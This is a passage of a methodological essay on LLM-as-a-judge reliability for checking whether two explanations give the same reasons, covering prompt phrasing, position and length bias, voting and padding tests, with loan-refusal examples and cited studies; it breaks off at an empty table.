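Queen and colleagues chose the task-aware prompt because it had the highest F1. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of the judge's matches that people confirm, so it depends on the mix of pairs. If p is the share of pairs that people call the same, and TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates, then

F1 = 2 × TPR × p / [TPR × p + p + (1 − TNR)(1 − p)].

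If we solve this formula for p using each row of the table, we get about 33% matching pairs for the task-agnostic prompt, 44% for the task-aware prompt and 56% for the evidence-aware prompt. But the team tested all three prompts on the same reviewed set, so p should be the same each time.

The task-agnostic and evidence-aware prompts have the same true negative rate, but the evidence-aware prompt has a lower true positive rate. If both were scored on the same pairs, the evidence-aware prompt must have the lower F1, yet the table lists 0.723 for it and 0.615 for the task-agnostic prompt. Averaging the F1 scores for "same" and "different" would not explain this, because the evidence-aware prompt would score lower on both. Perhaps the judge gave no usable answer for some pairs, and those pairs differed between prompts, or perhaps one of the figures is wrong.

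The set is also very small. The published margins of error on these rates are 0.004 or less, but with at most 40 pairs, the standard error of a rate of 0.45 is at least 0.08. The gap between 0.45 and 0.375 is three pairs at most. If we trust the two error rates and ignore the reported F1, the task-aware prompt still comes first, since neither of the other prompts has a lower rate of either error. But with an even mix of pairs, its F1 would be 0.78 and the task-agnostic prompt's would be 0.76, which is weak evidence for preferring one to the other.

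The evidence-aware result is more surprising, because one would expect a judge given the paper to do better. Queen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. The judge may check whether the explanations are correct instead of whether they correspond, or the paper may take up so much of the prompt that the judge attends less to its task.

In the loan example, this would be like giving the judge the applicant's whole file. If the file showed that her debts were modest, the judge might say that A and B don't match because both are wrong, even though they give the same reason. An experimenter could test the two conjectures by replacing the paper with an unrelated one of the same length. If the true positive rate fell just as far, length would be the more likely cause.

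### What the task-aware judge reported

The team then used the task-aware judge to measure how often the models' explanations matched the curators'. GPT-4o's explanations matched 48.6% of the time with no examples in its prompt, and 70.4% of the time with 30 examples of codes with the curators' explanations. These raw rates include the judge's false matches.

Queen and colleagues hypothesize that the examples taught GPT-4o to write in the curators' style, which made the judge more likely to call the explanations similar. If so, the judge was responding to wording despite instructions in its prompt to ignore it, and much of the 22-point gain would come from style rather than from the reasons given.

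GPT-4o's rate may have risen for other reasons. The examples also showed it what kind of evidence the curators look for, so the reasons themselves may have become more like the curators'. And the judge compared explanations only for papers where the model had chosen the right code, a set that differed between conditions. Llama 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini also saw examples, but their rates rose by only about three points each, from 53.4% to 56.4% and from 65.7% to 68.3%. A general effect of style would probably have raised them more. A direct test would be to rewrite GPT-4o's original explanations in the curators' style without changing the reasons, then run the judge again.

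The paper lists the judge among its limitations and calls for more extensive validation.

### Asking the same question in other words

CGBench's prompts differ in content, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of phrasing. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang's *JudgeSense* (2026) tested that effect with 25 judges and 880 items on four other tasks. For each item, they wrote the instruction in two ways. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both requiring a yes or no.

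A judge may also change its answer when it reads an identical prompt twice. To avoid blaming the wording for this, they ran each judge again on the same prompt and computed

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep.

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which a judge's two answers match. JSS_para compares its answers to the two wordings of the prompt, and JSS_rep compares two answers to the same wording. If a judge's answers match on 90% of items across the two wordings and on 98% when the same wording is repeated, ΔJSS is 0.90 − 0.98 = −0.08.

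| Task | Form of the answer | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|
| How well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | −0.057 |
| Which of two responses is better (preference judging) | A or B | −0.045 |
| Which of two passages better answers a query | A or B | −0.034 |

These averages leave out judges that repeated their own verdicts on fewer than 90% of a task's items, because their agreement is already too low to fall much further. Including them changes the first figure to −0.158 and hardly affects the others.

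None of the four tasks involves rating agreement between two texts. In the second, the judge answers yes or no, as an agreement judge might, but it reads one statement instead of comparing two texts, so the figure of about six points is only a rough guide. Judges also vary a great deal. On the summaries, a Claude Haiku model gave the same grade almost every time it reread a prompt but changed about a fifth of its grades when the wording changed, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only about six points. Within one family of models, size did not predict which models were more stable.

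The method assumes that both wordings ask the same thing. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, one instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no, so judges that followed it correctly looked unstable. They have since checked the new instructions for such reversals, but no independent person or model has rated whether the 40 pairs of instructions are equivalent.

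"Do these explanations agree?" is a different question from "Do these explanations give the same reasons?", though the two are easy to confuse. A judge could fairly answer yes to the first for A and C because they reach the same verdict.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a larger effect in preference judging. Switching between two prompts that the paper treats as equivalent changed which answer won the majority of 20 trials in five of 20 cases (ten questions and two judges). With so few cases, the 95% interval around that 25% runs from roughly 9% to 49%. Only one of the prompts contained step-by-step instructions, so they differed in more than phrasing, and the larger study is probably the better guide to the effect of phrasing alone.

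How much the wording matters depends on what the auditor reports. Suppose a judge calls 80 of 100 pairs the same under one wording, and a second wording changes ten of those verdicts to "different" and ten others to "same". The agreement rate is still 80%, although 20 verdicts have changed. An auditor who reports only the rate could ignore this. But if the auditor sends the pairs judged different to a person for review, only ten of the original 20 would still be among them.

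Anyone with a set of labelled pairs can test two or three wordings on it, running each one twice. This takes little effort and measures the effect of wording on the task itself.

### What the judge has to compare

Changing the question itself can make a big difference, as Arunkumar found when GPT-6 Luna rated single explanations.

CGBench's prompt combines its two conditions in one answer. If the judge answers "no", the auditor can't tell whether the explanations cite different evidence or draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Asking about evidence and conclusions separately would show which. For B and the text about misreported income, the judge should answer yes on evidence and no on conclusion. A third question, whether either explanation gives a reason that the other lacks, would cover D. D'Arcy and colleagues similarly had GPT-4 rate relatedness and specificity separately.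 CGBench did not compare separate questions with a combined one, so it is still unclear whether separate questions make the judge more accurate.

People can need several rounds to agree on a definition. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) wanted a legal expert to rate whether passages from a court case "support" the finding that someone's rights were violated. Partly to agree on what "support" meant, four legal experts independently labelled three pilot cases, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated the process with nine more cases. "The same reason" is hardly clearer, so the prompt for an agreement judge should probably be tested and revised in the same way.

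### A yes or no, or a grade

Judging the summaries was the only task in JudgeSense with a graded answer, and rewording the prompt had by far the largest effect there. This could be partly because five options leave more room for small changes than two. But the effect was still the largest of the four tasks when Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the grades into two groups. Coherence is also a vaguer quality than factual accuracy, which may matter as much as the scale. Each task had only one form of answer, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

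Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the items the same and changed the scale. Six models and twelve graduate students rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which for n items and k raters is

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / [MS_I + (k − 1) MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E)].

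MS_I, MS_R and MS_E measure the variation between items, between raters, and the remaining variation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores. Suppose that people rate three pairs of explanations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a judge rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The ordinary correlation is 1, but MS_I is 0.08, MS_R is 0.06 and MS_E is 0, so the ICC is 0.08/0.12, or 0.67.

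Across all items, the models' average ratings agreed most with people's on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so this result concerns the range of numbers, not the number of options. The study did not test a yes-or-no format.

One of its six benchmarks, STS-B, asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, which is closer to rating agreement than anything in JudgeSense. Each model's scores on STS-B stayed consistent when the scale changed, but scores on summaries and open-ended answers were much less consistent. The STS-B result is mildly reassuring for judges that rate agreement on a scale, although sentences with similar meanings, such as A and C, can give different reasons.

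An auditor who only needs to know whether the reasons changed will have to turn a grade into a yes or no anyway, and on this evidence it seems safer to ask the judge for a yes or no. A grade is more useful when partial overlap matters, though matching atomic reasons shows the overlap more clearly.

### Worked examples

Examples in the prompt are another way to define a match. CGBench gave examples to the models that wrote the explanations, not to the judge. Namazov and colleagues gave examples to judges, but for a task other than rating agreement. Their judges read one set of passages from a European Court of Human Rights case and rated whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. Two automatic techniques and one legal expert each selected passages from ten cases, which made 30 sets. A second expert's ratings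 served as the reference.

Three judges rated the sets without examples, then with four examples that included the second expert's own brief comments, and then with a polished version of the same comments. Their agreement with the expert, in Cohen's kappa, was as follows:

| Judge and question | No examples | Original comments | Polished comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, sufficient | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
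| Llama 3.1, sufficient | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral, sufficient | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2, supports | −0.23 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1, supports | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral, supports | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Polishing the comments hardly changed the results for sufficiency and lowered all three for support. But with only 30 sets, the intervals are very wide. The interval for the best result, Llama's 0.40, runs from 0.05 to 0.71. So the table shows no sign that polishing helps, but it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Adding examples to the prompt raised Gemma's agreement with the expert on both questions and lowered Llama's on both. These models are old, and a current judge might use the examples better.

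On sufficiency, the examples made the two judges agree with each other much more without making them much more accurate. Kappa between Mixtral and Gemma was 0.19 without examples, 0.52 with the original comments and 0.87 with the polished ones. But with the polished comments, their agreement with the expert was only 0.19 and 0.21. Testing the prompt by checking whether the two judges agree would therefore have overstated the improvement.

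One possible cause is that the judges learned from the examples how often to answer "insufficient". The expert rejected most of the automatic selections on both questions, so many of the examples must have had negative answers. Most pairs of explanations from one model may well give the same reasons, so randomly drawn examples could teach a judge to answer "same" nearly every time. It would be better to include both matching and differing pairs, including near misses such as A and C, and to keep these pairs out of the test set.

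The judges also copied the tone of the comments. In one case the expert had dismissed the passages as "just random words". Mixtral described them as "just a bunch of random facts" after seeing the expert's original comments as examples, and as "incomplete" after seeing the polished versions. Its verdict was "insufficient" both times, so in this case the wording changed only its explanation.

### Reasoning first, and pairs that are unclear

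Many prompts tell the judge to reason before it answers. CGBench's does too, but then specifies a reply with the decision first and the explanation after it, and its last lines ask for only a yes or no. The legal prompts also put the decision first, followed by the confidence and then the explanation. A language model writes its reply in order, so an explanation that follows the decision can't influence that decision. Models that reason in a separate text before they reply are an exception.

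Neither study shows whether writing out the reasoning first would reduce false matches. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the prompt with step-by-step instructions generally produced less consistent verdicts, but its wording also differed in other ways, so the instructions may not be the cause. The question is easy to settle with labelled pairs, by keeping the criteria fixed and changing only whether the reasoning or the verdict comes first. When comparing explanations, the judge could first list the reasons in each text and then decide, which would make a single call more like the design with atomic reasons.

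A prompt can also let the judge answer "unclear". CGBench's reviewers could rate a pair neutral, but its judge had to answer yes or no. CGBench dropped the neutral pairs before computing the error rates. An audit can't drop its difficult pairs, and the judge may well make more errors on them.

If the prompt offers an "unclear" option, the auditor has to decide how to count those answers. Suppose a judge calls 60 of 100 pairs the same, 25 different and 15 unclear. The agreement rate is 60% if unclear pairs count as different, 71% if the auditor leaves them out, and 75% if they count as the same. The same issue arises when a judge gives no usable answer. In JudgeSense, a Claude Sonnet model declined to answer about a quarter of the items that asked which passage better answers a query, and Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded these refusals separately from badly formatted replies.

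An alternative is to sample the judge's answer repeatedly, as CGBench does. A majority vote counts a pair as a match whether it gets 11 "yes" answers out of 20 or all 20, but if the auditor keeps the counts, a person can review the pairs with close votes. This finds pairs on which the judge's answers vary, but not those on which it is consistently wrong.

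## Does it matter which explanation the judge reads first?

A judge that chooses the better of two answers may favour whichever it reads first. This is position bias, a change in the judge's output caused only by the order of the texts. A judge that rates whether two explanations give the same reasons doesn't choose between them, so order can only raise or lower its rating of the pair.

The order could matter if the judge uses the first text as a checklist for the second. Suppose explanation A says only that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. Explanation D says the same and adds that she has changed jobs three times. If the judge reads A first, it finds A's only reason in D and answers "same". If it reads D first, it doesn't find the job changes in A and answers "different". The right answer depends on the standard in the prompt, but if that standard treats both texts alike,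 one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

### An error rate without human labels

If A gives the same reasons as B, then B gives the same reasons as A, so the correct verdict is the same in both orders. If the judge's verdict changes when the order is swapped, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong, and we can tell that the judge made an error without knowing which one it is.

Let the judge rate N pairs in both orders, which makes 2N verdicts. If d is the share of pairs whose verdict changes, those pairs contribute dN errors. If w is the share of pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders, those contribute another 2wN. The error rate averaged over both orders is then

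error = (dN + 2wN) / 2N = d/2 + w ≥ d/2.

If the judge changes its verdict on 12 of 100 pairs when the order is swapped, d is 12%, and at least 12 of the 200 verdicts (6%) are wrong. If the judge also gets five of the other 88 pairs wrong both times, the error rate is 11%. These error rates are averages over the two orders, and the 12 errors could all fall in one order.

The error in graded ratings has a similar lower bound. If the correct rating is t and the judge gives r₁ in one order and r₂ in the other, then |r₁ − t| + |r₂ − t| is at least |r₁ − r₂|, whatever t is. If a pair gets 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the two ratings are off by at least 0.2 on average.

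The bound holds whatever caused the change, but some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. As with rewordings, rerunning identical prompts measures how many. If 5% of verdicts change on a rerun and 12% change when the explanations swap places, order probably accounts for about seven of the 12 percentage points.

The test does not measure w. A judge that answers "same" to every pair never changes its verdict, so it passes with d = 0 but gets every pair whose reasons differ wrong.

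It also requires a symmetric question. The answer to "Does the second explanation cover all the reasons in the first?" is yes when A comes before D and no when D comes before A, so the verdict should change with the order. To test a prompt like this, each text must keep its role when the order changes. For example, A could be labeled "reference" in both orders, so that only its position changes.

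### Order in similarity and matching tasks

People's similarity ratings can depend on order. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated a study in which the psychologists Tversky and Gati asked two groups of people to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20. The two groups saw the countries in each pair in opposite orders. People gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first, so they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. One explanation is that the first country determines which features people look for, and a prominent country has many features that the other lacks. The checklist reading of D and A would work in the same way.

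Uprety and colleagues tested eight models on the 21 pairs at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is) and with three wordings, for 96 combinations. They looked for combinations with a significant order effect in the same direction as in people that disappeared when both orders appeared in one prompt. They report nine in the text but list eight in the table. With a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to about five. The results were also inconsistent across settings. GPT-4 met both criteria at one temperature with one wording, and Llama 3 8B did so at two temperatures with a different wording. These models are old, and most combinations showed no significant effect.

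GPT-4 and both Llama 3 models rated the two orders identically when both appeared in one prompt. This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because a model can repeat the rating it has just written. An auditor can avoid this problem by sending the two orders in separate calls.

Order has had small effects in tests with a yes-or-no question. In *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020), swapping the two sentences in each pair changed more than 3% of the paraphrase labels given by BERT, an early language model trained here as a classifier.

 

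Sheffield, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Is It JUST Semantics?*, ran a larger test with ten open models. They wrote 90 sentences containing the word "just" in six senses, such as "only" and "recently", and asked the models whether two sentences used it in the same sense. They tested all 4,005 pairs in both orders and scored each by how much more probable "yes" was than "no", rescaled from 0 to 1. The scores were nearly the same in both orders, though even a small shift could change the verdict for pairs near the cut-off.

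The same experiment shows that stable verdicts can be wrong. Most of the models failed to separate the four subtler senses clearly, although their answers hardly depended on order.

One test of order used explanations, but the judge had to choose among them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate individual human annotators' labels and explanations. DeepSeek V4 Pro then compared a model's output with the work of four annotators on the same item and chose the annotator whose work the output most resembled. The researchers ran each item in four orders, so that the annotator being imitated appeared once in every position. Accuracy was one to eight points higher in the best order than in the worst, and usually two to six.

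Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that order didn't determine the result of their comparison of training methods, since the newer method did at least as well as the older one in 14 of 16 comparisons. But on one of their two datasets, the judge identified the intended annotator only 28% to 33% of the time for the trained models. That is 3 to 8 points above the 25% expected by chance, so a change of even a few points would be relatively large. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual choices change. And because this judge picks one of several positions, it can favour a particular position, which a judge that only decides whether two explanations agree can't do.

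The position of a difference within a text may also affect the score. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, had seven models rate the similarity of two documents from 0 to 100, where the documents were identical except for one altered sentence. Moving that sentence between the first and second half changed the scores of five models by about one point or less. GPT-4o gave scores up to 5.3 points lower when the sentence came early, and Gemma 4 up to 6.0 points lower. Removing the descriptions of the score bands from the prompt cut Gemma's largest gap from 6.0 points to 0.9.

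For explanations, the equivalent is whether D mentions the job changes first or last. Reordering the reasons within D would reveal this effect, but swapping A and D would not. A change in the rating would not always be an error, since some writers put their main reason first.

### What carries over from preference judging

Position bias is common in preference judging, and stronger judges seem to have less of it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of two answers changed 32.0% of a small Qwen model's verdicts, but only 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts, though this was on a single dataset.

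The direction of a model's bias can change from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the same position in both orders 300 times, and 273 of those choices were for the second position. Since the direction reversed between these two preference tasks, there is little reason to expect either result to predict how the model rates agreement.

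The effect of order also depends on the kind of pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that judges always declared a tie between identical plain answers, but order began to matter when only one answer displayed citations. An auditor should therefore run the swap test on pairs like those in the audit. Identical explanations can't reveal an order effect, because swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged.

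The arithmetic for preference verdicts with the order swapped doesn't apply to judgments of sameness either. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) writes a preference verdict as q + b when a given answer comes first and −q + b when it comes second, where q is the judge's preference for that answer and b is its bias toward the first slot. Half the difference between the two verdicts gives q, and half their sum gives b.

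For an agreement rating, let t be the correct rating, c the judge's general lean towards "same", and o the effect of putting one particular text first. The two ratings are

r₁ = t + c + o and r₂ = t + c − o.

Averaging the two ratings removes o and leaves t + c. The correct rating, t, and c are both the same in either order, so no combination of the two ratings can separate them.

### Using both orders

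Judging both orders doubles the number of calls, and the auditor must decide how to handle split verdicts. Suppose the judge calls 70 of 100 pairs the same in both orders, 18 different in both, and 12 the same in only one. Averaging counts each split pair as half a match, so the agreement rate is 76%. That is fine for a summary figure, but it leaves the 12 split pairs unclassified.

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a split verdict as a tie in preference judging, which makes sense because two answers can be equally good. When the judge is comparing reasons, a split verdict means only that the question is unsettled, so it is better to count the pair as undecided and have a person read it. Some of these pairs will probably overlap partially, as A and D do.

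An auditor who worries mostly about false matches can count split pairs as different if nobody is available to read them. A pair then counts as a match only if the judge says so in both orders, so there can't be more false matches than in either order alone. Some true matches will also be lost.

Choosing the order at random for each pair needs no extra calls and keeps order effects from being mistaken for other effects. For example, if one model's explanations always came before another's, an order effect could look like a difference between the models. Randomizing the order doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate, though.

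Lists need shuffling too. D'Arcy and colleagues shuffled theirs when they used GPT-4 to match whole lists of review comments. Five reasons have 120 orders, but five rotations put each reason in every position once. Rotations mostly keep the same reasons next to each other, so random shuffles are safer if neighbouring reasons might influence the match. Scoring each pair of reasons in a separate call avoids the problem but takes more calls.

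The order of the answer options can also bias a judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that graded a single text against a rubric, and found that the order of the rubric's options biased their choices. If an agreement judge tends to pick the first option and the prompt always lists "same" first, swapping the explanations will not reveal the bias, which becomes part of c. Listing "different" first in half of the calls would remove it.

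### What more votes can fix

In CGBench, Queen and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair, covering both orders, and used the majority answer. Voting works well against random variation. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run would be expected to.

But a majority vote finds the answer that the judge gives most often, which may be wrong. Suppose that the judge calls A and B the same in 80% of runs, and A and C the same in 60%. A and B do give the same reason, and A and C don't. If the runs are independent, the chance of a wrong verdict is as follows:

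| Pair | One run | Majority of 11 | Majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| A and C | 60% | 75% | 83% |

Voting nearly eliminates the error on A and B but makes the error on A and C more likely. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that the majority needed 11 trials on average to match the judge's own verdict over 50 trials with 95% probability. This helps estimate how many votes a stable answer needs, but the 50-trial verdict may itself be wrong.

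*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows the limit in preference judging, using 23 pairs of systems for which human votes produced a clear winner. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to match the human result on eight pairs at any number of verdicts tested. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each failed on only one, so the stronger model isn't always the more reliable judge.

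Pooling the votes from both orders can also hide an order effect. If all ten runs with A first return "same" but only one of the ten with D first does, the pooled vote is 11 to 9 for "same". An auditor who keeps a separate count for each order will see that the verdict depends almost entirely on order.

Adding different judges helps only as far as their errors differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

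n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges with ρ = 0.21 are worth about 3.5. Among the most accurate judges the correlation was 0.56, and at that level ten would be worth only 1.7. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates judges across the items to cancel their individual biases, but it measures those biases relative to the panel's average. If every judge on the panel leans towards "same", the average leans too.

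This matters for explanations too, since even after voting, CGBench's judge accepted as matching most of the pairs that reviewers had called different. Measuring this bias requires pairs with known answers, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise treats human labels as essential for correcting a judge's bias. For an agreement judge, the labeled set needs many pairs like A and C, which look alike but give different reasons.

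## How do length and detail affect the rating?

An explanation can be longer because it gives another reason, as D does compared with A, or because it repeats a reason or adds polite phrases. Only the extra reason can change whether two explanations agree. Length bias is a change in the rating caused by length alone, so measuring it requires varying the length while keeping the reasons the same. Explanations with more reasons also match others more often by luck, because each extra reason is another chance of a match.

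### When the longer text gives another reason

Explanation A gives only the applicant's debts as a reason, and D adds her job changes. A judge should therefore answer "no" if asked whether they give exactly the same reasons, and "yes" if asked whether D includes all of A's reasons. If the question is whether they share a main reason, the prompt needs a rule for choosing one when an explanation doesn't rank its reasons, such as taking the first reason given.

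If a judge answers "no" because only one explanation mentions job changes, it is responding to a difference in reasons, not to length. If agreement falls as the gap in word count grows, the cause may simply be that longer explanations contain more reasons. A correlation between length and agreement therefore isn't evidence of length bias.

The more likely error is for the judge to say that A and D give exactly the same reasons, because it finds A's reason in D and doesn't check D for others. CGBench's instruction to tolerate added detail could encourage this. Because of the false match, the applicant might pay off her debts and then be refused again over her jobs.

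An auditor can guard against this by asking separately whether D covers A and whether A covers D. Two "yes" answers mean the reasons are the same, and only one "yes" means one explanation contains the other.

### More chances of a match

Suppose a lender has 20 possible reasons for refusal, and a model picks some of them at random. If it picks two, the chance that debts are among them is 10%. If it picks ten, the chance is 50%. The match with A would be real, but it would tell us little about whether the model had the same grounds for refusal.

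A long list of reasons also gives the judge more chances to make a false match. If the judge wrongly matches two different reasons 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, then comparing a single reason with a list of m reasons that all differ from it has a 1 − 0.95^m chance of producing at least one false match. That is 5% for a list of one, 23% for five and 40% for ten.

How much a long list of reasons inflates the result depends on the score used. Suppose one explanation gives a single reason, the other gives ten, and there is one match. Recall is 1 if the shorter explanation is the reference, but a symmetric score is only 2 × 1/(1 + 10) = 0.18. An auditor who reports only recall will favour models that list many reasons.

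### Reasons vague enough to match anything

A sixth explanation, V, is "The overall financial profile was weak." High debts and low savings are both examples of a weak profile, so a lenient judge could match V with both A and C, even though A and C give different reasons. The applicant can't tell from V whether she should pay off her debts or save more.

Fixing the number of reasons, as MetaJudge does, limits how many vague reasons an explanation can contain. But a model with one real reason may invent four more to fill a list of five. If the explanations already exist, the auditor has to drop some reasons from the longer lists, and those may be the reasons that changed.

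One-to-one matching prevents V's single reason from matching both debts and savings. It makes no difference when the judge compares V with A, since each has only one reason. It also lowers the rating when two explanations split the same reason differently.

Requiring specific evidence deals with V. The judge in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives no credit for a general reason that doesn't point to where the fault lies. Applied strictly to loan explanations, this rule could reject A and B as a match because A cites no figure. It would also give 0 to two copies of V, even though they give the same reason. A better rule for an audit is to count a match only when both explanations name the same factor, and to record vague reasons separately.

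Figures can mislead a judge too. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias" in judges of answer quality: they favour answers with numbers, citations or technical terms, whether or not these are correct. If an agreement judge had a similar bias towards figures, it might match B with the explanation that uses the same 55% to suggest misreported income.

### Length bias in preference judging

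Most measurements of length bias come from preference judging. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, had people and models choose the better of two spoken replies in a dialogue. They summarise the result as a length bias of 17.3% for models and 12.9% for people. These figures are the share of comparisons that the longer reply won minus the share that the shorter one won:

| Judge | Longer reply won | Shorter reply won | Difference, in points |
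|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 43.5% | 12.9 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.1 |

The 17.3 figure comes from the most extreme of the three models. Gemini preferred longer replies much less strongly than people did, although Du and colleagues conclude that models have a substantially greater length bias than people. The gap between people and Qwen-Omni-Turbo is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for how often they chose the longer reply overlap (53.6% to 59.3% for people and 56.7% to 60.6% for the model).

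The replies also differed in content, so some of the longer ones may have won because they were better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the information they add. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), people favoured the longer written answer slightly more than models did. *AudioJudge* (2025) partly controls for quality by comparing only spoken replies that had been rated equal, and every model still preferred the longer one.

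Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, came closer to isolating length. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, and five judges then compared each original with its expanded version. The score is again the share of choices for the longer text minus the share for the shorter, this time on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4's score means it chose the shorter text only six more times than the longer. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges, including the two that hadn't favored padding, chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

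Length can affect judges' accuracy as well as which answer they prefer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by length. The effect on accuracy varied by dataset, and on some datasets longer answers were no harder to judge.

None of this settles how length affects agreement ratings. A judge might lower its rating because only one explanation contains filler, or raise it because both contain the same filler. It could make both errors, and neither would appear as a preference for longer texts.

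### Length in tasks closer to comparing explanations

Aksoy and colleagues had seven models rate the similarity of two documents that differed in one sentence. They also varied the number of identical sentences around it, so that documents ranged from one sentence to 19. All seven models gave longer documents higher average scores. This is reasonable for overall similarity. If the score were the percentage of unchanged sentences, it would be 50 for a two-sentence document and 90 for a ten-sentence one.

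Overlooking a one-sentence difference between long documents would be a serious error when comparing reasons, because refusal letters often share standard paragraphs and differ only in the sentence that gives the reason. When Aksoy and colleagues inserted "not" into one sentence of a document with 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. With a cut-off of 90, an auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol would count almost every such pair as a match. A prompt that asks about reasons may reduce the problem, but removing the standard paragraphs first is safer.

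Surrounding sentences from an unrelated document raised the average score more than the original context did in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that the original context can contradict the altered sentence and so make the change seem more important.

Length can also lower a score. In another version, Gemma 4 broke each document into short statements of who did what, and code counted exact matches between the two lists. Even identical documents averaged 58 out of 100, because the model split the same text differently each time. One sentence about a ship scored 33 against itself because one pass called the ship "Stork" and the other "the half-built sloop". Scores for identical documents fell from 71 for those of up to three sentences to 53 for those of 14 or more. Judges that match atomic reasons by meaning should be less affected,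 but a longer explanation can still be split in more ways.

In answer matching, a judge also compares two texts, deciding whether a free-text answer agrees with a reference answer. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models as judges. Long answers of 10 to 15 sentences generally scored lower than short ones of three or four. However, the models that wrote the answers produced the long ones from scratch, so the long answers may also have differed in content, including having more mistakes.

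Khatore and colleagues also tested vague answers that hedged between possibilities. To a question about the light emitted by lithium, a normal answer put the wavelengths at one-ninth of hydrogen's. The vague version described them as shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number". They conclude that vagueness doesn't raise scores and often lowers them. That holds for most of their yes-or-no results, but their graded results on one set of science questions are less clear. Vague answers written by a small Qwen model got slightly higher average grades than normal answers in seven of eight comparisons, while those written by GPT-4.1 mini got lower average grades in all eight. A vague reason like V could therefore get partial credit from a judge that gives grades, even if a yes-or-no judge would reject it.

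*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) held meaning fixed more carefully, but its judges rated how relevant a single passage was to a search query. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened or expanded the passages, and the researchers kept only the versions it classified as unchanged in meaning. Four small open models consistently gave the shortened passages lower ratings. Expansion raised the ratings of passages that had scored low and sometimes lowered those of passages that had scored high. Part of the expansion result could be an artefact, since ratings at either end of the scale can move in only one direction. The effect of shortening is harder to dismiss, although the same model rewrote and checked the passages, so some changes in meaning may have gone undetected.

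### A padding test for agreement ratings

An auditor can measure length bias by adding filler to pairs of explanations with known labels. In an explanation of a loan refusal, for example, the sentence "We reviewed the application under our usual lending procedure" adds nine words but no reason. "She has also changed jobs three times this year" adds nine words too, but gives a reason for the refusal. Because the two sentences have the same number of words, length can't explain any difference in how they affect the rating.

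The table shows how a sound judge should respond if the first reason in each explanation is the main one. The last column gives the symmetric score from matching atomic reasons.

| Pair | Same reasons? | Same main reason? | Second covers first? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
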